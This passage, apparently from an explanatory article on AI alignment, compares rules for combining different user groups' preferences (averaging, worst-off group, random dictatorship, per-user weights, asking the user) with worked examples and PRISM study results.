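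The same paper shows what a single reward does to a minority. GPT-4 played users from two groups with opposing tastes, and the researchers varied the mix:

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Even when the majority outnumbered the minority only 2 to 1, the single reward predicted the minority's choices no better than a coin toss. Models trained to help the worst-off group had win rates 1 to 8 percentage points higher, for both groups, than models trained on a single reward from an even mix of the two. But the test used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

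The worst-off rule's weakness is that it ignores group size. If the second group made up only 1% of users, the rule would still pick B, even though the average would favour A by 0.76. The result also depends on how the developer divides users into groups, since a small enough group can have almost any taste. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) explores a less extreme way to protect groups. It examines whether the best guarantee found by Gölz and colleagues can hold for many overlapping groups at once.

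Any shared reward also gives people a reason to misreport what they want. If weights are averaged, the first group could claim to care far more about the dose than it does. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count has this problem too. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, but in the example it would choose A 60% of the time and reduce the average value from 2.64 to 2.26.

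Separate weights for each user avoid the conflict and most of the incentive to exaggerate, since each person's answers affect only the responses they receive. If every user in the example got their preferred summary, the average value would rise to 3.12. In practice, though, the PRISM results suggest that developers can't yet estimate separate weights well enough to gain much.

Developers can sometimes avoid choosing between groups. A short, plain summary with the right dose and no side effects would be worth 3.2 to the first group and 3.6 to the second. Nobody would prefer A or B to it, so it would be chosen over both whether the developer went by the average score, the majority's preference or the worst-off group's score. Developers could find such compromises by scoring a range of responses with each group's weights before settling on a rule.

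All these rules count only the preferences of the person who makes the request. They leave out the father who takes the medicine, even though B could hurt him. If the wrong dose is dangerous, the developer should make the right dose mandatory regardless of the weights, and use a rule for combining preferences only for the remaining requirements.

### Asking the user

A model that doesn't know which group a user belongs to can ask her to choose between short samples of A and B, then follow her choice. If the randomness in people's choices is just error, asking this one question raises the average value from 2.64, when the model always writes B, to 2.91. That is more than half of the gain from knowing every user's group, even though 31% of the first group pick the wrong sample.

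People also seem to prefer being asked what they want to having it inferred. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated ways of personalising AI from 0 to 100 for usefulness, comfort and their sense of control. Methods that rely on explicit ratings or stated preferences averaged 74.2, and methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 52.5.

Users' answers can go straight into the prompt, without new training. Fradkin and colleagues turned each simulated user's strongest preferences into up to four plain instructions, such as a preference for concise responses. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was predicted to beat its ordinary responses 68% of the time, slightly more than picking the best of ten models' responses for each user. But 42% of the improvement over a fresh response without instructions came from links, which raise the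 predicted score whether or not they work. If links counted for nothing, the predicted win rate would be 61%.

*PRISM-X* shows that instructions can also backfire. Its descriptions of users came from demographics or summaries of old conversations, not from questions about the current request, and they made responses less popular than the generic model's. Much of the drop in popularity was due to the responses being shorter. Descriptions based only on demographics did worst, with an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for the summaries and 65 for the model with personal codes.

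Using demographics also made the PRISM predictions less accurate. A small example shows why a user's demographic group is such a poor guide to their weights. Suppose a quarter of users are over 65, and 55% of them belong to the second group, compared with 35% of younger users, a large difference. If the developer gives everyone the first group's weights, 40% of users get the wrong ones. Giving older users the second group's weights instead reduces this only to 37.5%. The new mistakes all affect older people who care most about the right dose and now get a model that gives it little weight.

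Income matters directly in the Pell Grant example. The assistant can ask every student whether they want to hear about financial aid, so it doesn't need to guess a student's income from their address or writing style.
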